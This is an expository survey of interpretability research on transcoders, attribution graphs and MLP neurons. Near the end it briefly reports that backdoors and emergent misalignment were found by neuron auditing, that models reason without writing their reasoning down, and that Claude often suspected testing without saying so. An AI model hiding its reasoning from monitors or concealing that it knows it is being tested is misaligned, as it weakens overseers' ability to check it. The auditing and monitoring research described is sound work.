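*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The simpler connections did not make the features worse, at least in models of this size.

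In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained larger CLTs, with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Anthropic was again trying to explain MLPs, as in the one-layer study, but the new dictionaries read from the residual stream, which is also where the MLPs get their input.

For the 18-layer model, the extra decoders give a CLT five times as many weights as a set of separate transcoders with the same number of latents in each layer. The model has 17 MLPs, so the separate transcoders need 17 encoders and 17 decoders, while the CLT needs 17 encoders and 153 decoders.

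When the largest CLT replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the researchers kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. CLTs reproduced the model's top predictions better than separate transcoders with the same total number of latents, and scored better on two automated tests of interpretability.

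### From Dallas to Austin

Ameisen and colleagues use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to each other and to the next token on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the possible next tokens and the CLT's reconstruction errors. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is a sum over every direct route from the decoder directions of $s$ to the encoder direction of $t$. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads to a later token. The researchers fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt and replace the MLPs with transcoder latents. This makes every route linear, so the edges into a feature add up to the input of its activation function.

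Including the reconstruction errors makes the graph's output exactly match the original model's. The researchers then remove the least influential nodes, typically nine out of ten, and group similar features by hand.

One prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, one path leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and another leads from the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use both a two-step inference and a shortcut.

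The team tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Haiku then named the capital of another state.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku answer with something other than a capital.
- Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which the team had found with a prompt about Oakland, made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

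The last test is strong evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The changes in other features are weaker evidence. The procedure holds the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the changes in Haiku's answers.

Unlike the single-layer analysis of the Bryant question, the graph orders the features. It also suggests where to intervene. A person still has to decide which features belong together. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

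### What the graphs leave out

The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is reconstruction error. The largest CLT for Haiku had a normalised error of about 22 percent. An error node has no inputs, so every path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user asks Haiku to write malware but scrambles the spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace what triggered the refusal.

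Fixed attention patterns cause a different problem. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before normalisation across tokens, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the token that is looking ($q$) and at the token it looks at ($k$). Writing both streams as sums of features splits the score into pairs:

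$$r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\,q}\, f_j^{\,k} \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

On the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from detecting the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunt names instead.

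For this work, the team went back to SAEs on the residual stream, now in every layer. The number of chains of attention heads that can link two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With an SAE in every layer, each link crosses only one layer. But the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt it was computed on. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding dictionaries for the attention layers to the transcoders, but errors built up from layer to layer. In mid-2025, transcoders were better for following MLPs and residual SAEs for following attention.

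### Skipped steps

A CLT can predict every MLP output correctly and still compute it differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the CLT had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. The CLT's shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the separate transcoders showed.

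To test the graphs more generally, the team made the same changes to features in the original model and in the CLT version. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two versions diverged further with each additional layer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that CLT training encourages such shortcuts. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

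$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without ever using a latent in the second. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the final answer. Separate transcoders recovered the two steps.

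The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while two latents that each write to one layer have a total length of 2. The same arithmetic can lead an SAE to merge "the" and physics into one latent, but here the latent merges two steps of a computation.

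Real models show a similar pattern. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas separate transcoders that were trained jointly had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the top prediction came from the first two layers when the graphs used a CLT, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers when they used separate transcoders. The Gemma dictionaries came from different projects, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

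The two kinds of dictionary can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped to produce "sell". Turning these features down changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. They accept that the CLT's explanation could be correct and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the transcoders.

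How much an unfaithful circuit matters depends on what the explanation is for. One reader of the work cared only if such circuits led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also want a circuit to show how the model computes its output. Repeated addition and long multiplication, for example, always give the same product but are different computations. This kind of difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through a problem or remembers the answer.

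Researchers still use both designs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B, while *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applied CLTs to a model of protein sequences. The critics' preferred fix is to penalise a latent's decoder vectors separately for each layer, so that writing to two layers incurs the same penalty as using two latents. They had not tested it, but someone who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed across the layers.

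## Are MLP neurons more interpretable than was thought in 2023?

Transcoders explain an MLP by replacing its neurons with a learned dictionary, which is only worthwhile if the neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023 they seemed to be, as the median neuron of the one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 in a blind rating. From November 2025 on, researchers at Transluce, and later at Goodfire and Anthropic, returned to the neurons of much larger models and found them far easier to work with. The 2023 rating relied heavily on the text that makes a neuron fire, while the later researchers also asked how few neurons a behaviour needs and what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

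### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents as the parts of a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the subject-verb agreement benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by their estimated influence on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the logit difference, then

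$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the difference with every unit at its average. If the difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit left alone, the circuit is 90 percent faithful. A second test averages only the units in the circuit, which should remove the preference for the correct verb.

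Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Equally faithful circuits of SAE latents were no smaller. The neuron circuits also had no reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the model itself.

This result depends on measuring the neurons after the nonlinearity. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP output, which required circuits about 100 times larger. Suppose one neuron encodes that the subject is plural. It writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, with 4,096 entries in Llama. If the vector points in a random direction, its 100 largest entries account for only about 17 percent of its squared length. A circuit built from output coordinates therefore needs thousands of units to describe what one neuron does.

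The result also depends on how the researchers estimate influence. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. With a method called RelP, the difference disappeared. RelP freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values on the current text, then computes a single gradient through this simpler model. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two numbers. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3, for example, gradient times value is 6 for each number, so the credits add up to 12, twice the product. Halving the gradient gives each number a credit of 3, and the credits add up to 6.

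RelP is used only to select the neurons. The faithfulness tests run on the original model, so RelP's simplification cannot make a circuit look better than it is. A poor attribution method selects the wrong neurons, which makes a circuit look larger than it needs to be. Poor attribution may account for some of the apparent advantage of SAEs in earlier work.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and the benchmark consists of sentences built from four templates. For a harder test, the team asked the chat version of Llama to name, for example, the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons for that question, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered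 the model's top answer as expected for every group except the one for states in general.

Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital for most of 50 such questions. Other neurons fitted their groups less well. One in the "say Austin" group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

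### How many neurons does a token need?

A circuit for one choice of verb can be small even if the model needs many neurons to process the sentence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) measured how many neurons the model needs overall, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the team set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

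They call this effect modest. A small rise in loss can accompany a larger loss of ability, as the GPT-4 dictionary showed, but the experiment does show that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This matters for interpretation because these strong activations are also the easiest to describe.

The test covered only one model, Qwen, and left its shared expert unchanged, which processes every token in addition to the experts that the router chooses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. If the neurons to keep are selected from the shared expert and the other experts together, keeping 12 percent is enough for the same rise in loss.

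The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the four families without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
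| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models get larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it drops from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold.

Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on the purpose. The share shows how selectively a model uses its neurons, and it favours large models. The number matters to someone who hopes to read everything that happens on one token, and 286,000 activations are far too many to read. For a narrow question, such as why the model predicted "are", the relevant figure is the size of the circuit, which neither measurement gives.

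Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but these come only from the tokens that the router sends to its expert. When the group sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group had not repeated this check on Goodfire's Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed.

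### Does each neuron have one job?

Goodfire's broader argument, which Cammarata (2026) makes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons.

Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. This is evidence against the idea that unrelated concepts mix because a network has too few neurons, since the smallest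 versions should then have had the most confusing neurons.

The essay also revisits a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. They had interpreted this as superposition and thought that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons of the one-layer model could only be zero or positive, but a gated neuron multiplies two numbers:

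$$h = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

| Gate $g$ | Other input $u$ | Activation $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

When the gate is open, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of its output vector. A neuron with a different function for each sign has two functions, so the estimate is more favorable than one for whole neurons would be.

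Cammarata also defines a single job broadly. As a neuron grows during training, it adds related uses, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The history makes the connection clear, but a rater who saw only the final examples might call them unrelated. The essay stresses that the 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak an activation must be before it stops counting. The inneratom-ai group plans a separate labelling study of this figure.

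Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations by their role in the model rather than by their subject. They trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons it affects, then group similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

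### Testing the descriptions

The Goodfire team had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Another model then received only the description and had to use it in several ways:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | Repairs 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most it could repair |
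| Input synthesis | Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

Detection is the easiest test to pass. A vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text, so 95 percent accuracy is weak evidence that the description is precise. Simulation is more demanding because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. If the best possible simulation could undo a loss increase of 0.008, a score of 73 percent means that the simulation based on the description undid about 0.006 of it. But this score covers only strong activations.

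Input synthesis is also stronger evidence because it tests whether a description generalises. A description based on known examples can fit accidental features of those examples, but synthesised text that activates a neuron more than anything in a large corpus shows that the description captures more than that. The description may still be incomplete, because a neuron with a second, unnoticed meaning could respond strongly to the first.

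Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability research is most needed for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The writer asks how the methods perform on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might take part in quite different behaviour on these inputs. The criticism applies equally to SAE latents, whose descriptions also come from a chosen sample of text. Goodfire's synthetic texts go beyond the corpus, but they are based on what the existing description suggests.

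### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron can fire on many kinds of text, but it always adds the same vector, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In a deep model, the vector has no fixed logit weights, because later layers can change its effect.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, approximates what those layers do with an average. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, introduced it. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the paper defines

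$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The derivative is a matrix that shows how a small change at one point affects the final layer's stream at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions. For a neuron at layer $\ell$ with output vector $w$, the scores

$$W_U\, J_\ell\, w$$

show which tokens the neuron tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. Apart from the final normalisation, replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit weights of the one-layer study. The older logit lens makes this replacement in deep models too, as if every layer used the same coordinates.

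Averaging removes whatever is specific to one context, which helps in finding a general meaning but can hide effects. If a direction raises the score of "bank" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the lens shows no effect. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, a version that groups activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

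*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to reconsider the usual objections to neurons as a basis for interpretability. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The true rate could be higher, because the lens reads only single tokens and may miss a second concept that takes several tokens to name.

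They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This can be true even though features changed direction from layer to layer in the crosscoder results. For example, an early layer might represent "Texas" along direction $a$, and a later MLP might read $a$ and write "Texas" along direction $b$. The feature would then have changed direction, even if $a$ and $b$ would each mean "Texas" at every layer.

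A third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so one can still follow how the model recalls it.

### How both sides can be right

One neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for two otherwise unrelated questions whose answers contain "John": one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (by tradition, John). For both, the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Its automatic description, which is based on what activates it, does not mention the name.

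A rater looking only at the activating text would reasonably call this neuron polysemantic, and a rater looking at its output would just as reasonably say that it has one meaning. A second, invented neuron shows what the output can reveal:

| Neuron | Fires on | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Gospel authorship, password cracking | "John" |
| Invented | Gospel authorship, weather reports | "John" and "rain", both every time |

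The invented neuron fires on unrelated inputs and also writes unrelated outputs. When it adds "John" to a weather report, another part of the model has to cancel the mistake. The single-neuron toy model from the one-layer study had this problem because its neuron served two contexts with different next tokens. Ratings based on inputs would be similar for the two neurons in the table, although only the second creates interference in the residual stream. According to Shone and Dunlap's figures, cases like the second are rare.

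The earlier objection is still valid. Suppose the real neuron fires on 100 tokens in a collection of documents, 90 about the Gospels and 10 about password cracking. Anyone using it to detect password cracking would be wrong on 90 of those 100 tokens. A dictionary with a separate latent for each subject would do much better. The ambiguity hardly matters for steering, because the neuron's output vector promotes "John" whatever the text is about.

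Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a method that breaks MLPs into subcomponents, which found fewer active subcomponents than there are neurons. If this is right, the residual stream may need a dictionary even where the neurons do not. However, the argument rests largely on toy models, and the detection problem remains whichever explanation is correct.

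### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readings, without using labelled training examples.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results would fit the idea that a neuron's effect on the model is often less ambiguous than what activates it, but they don't prove it. The classifiers may also have detected harmful text better because they can combine information from the whole activation vector.

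A neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream, so steering with it works much like steering with an SAE latent. The model already contains these neuron directions, and each is linked to the layer and neuron that write it. Dictionary directions have to be learned through training, and a dictionary trained on the residual stream cannot show where a feature came from.

Individual neurons also make it possible to compare a model directly with its finetuned version, because the same neurons exist in both. An SAE trained on the original model may not fit the finetuned one, whereas neurons need no new training. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to look for behaviour that finetuning had deliberately introduced, including emergent misalignment and backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present), and the neurons helped an auditor find such behaviour. They also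 examined "unlearning", training that is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

### What laboratories now read

Interest in neurons revived as the large laboratories were moving away from trying to decompose their models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed direction, towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

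Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including in recent cybersecurity incidents. To do this, it often needs to know what a model represented at a particular moment, which is a narrower question than how all the model's parts work.

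Researchers still use dictionaries on the residual stream. In June 2026 Anthropic described them as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, but awkward to use on whole conversations. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In one experiment in the fellowship programme, researchers trained an SAE on the residual vector averaged over a complete turn of a conversation. When asked which features described a turn more completely, a Claude model chose these over ordinary features 77 percent of the time. Ordinary features were better for picking out one turn from ten, with 95 percent accuracy against 74 percent.

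Anthropic has also begun to translate residual vectors directly into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One receives a residual vector $h$ from a middle-to-late layer and writes a text $z$ describing it. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

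$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where AR is the second copy. This is the reconstruction term of an ordinary SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of active latents. The resulting autoencoders explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

This error can be low even when the text is false or unreadable. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then discourages the writer from drifting too far from readable language. The explanations still contain false details; for a passage about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over neighbouring tokens and check important findings by other methods. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, rebuilt the vector and used the difference to steer Claude Opus 4.6. This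 changed the planned rhyme in a poem about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more practical test, in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic has also used the method in audits before releasing models, and the results suggested that Claude often suspected it was being tested without saying so. But the method writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it explains, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. Neuron activations need no extra computation because the model already produces them as it runs.
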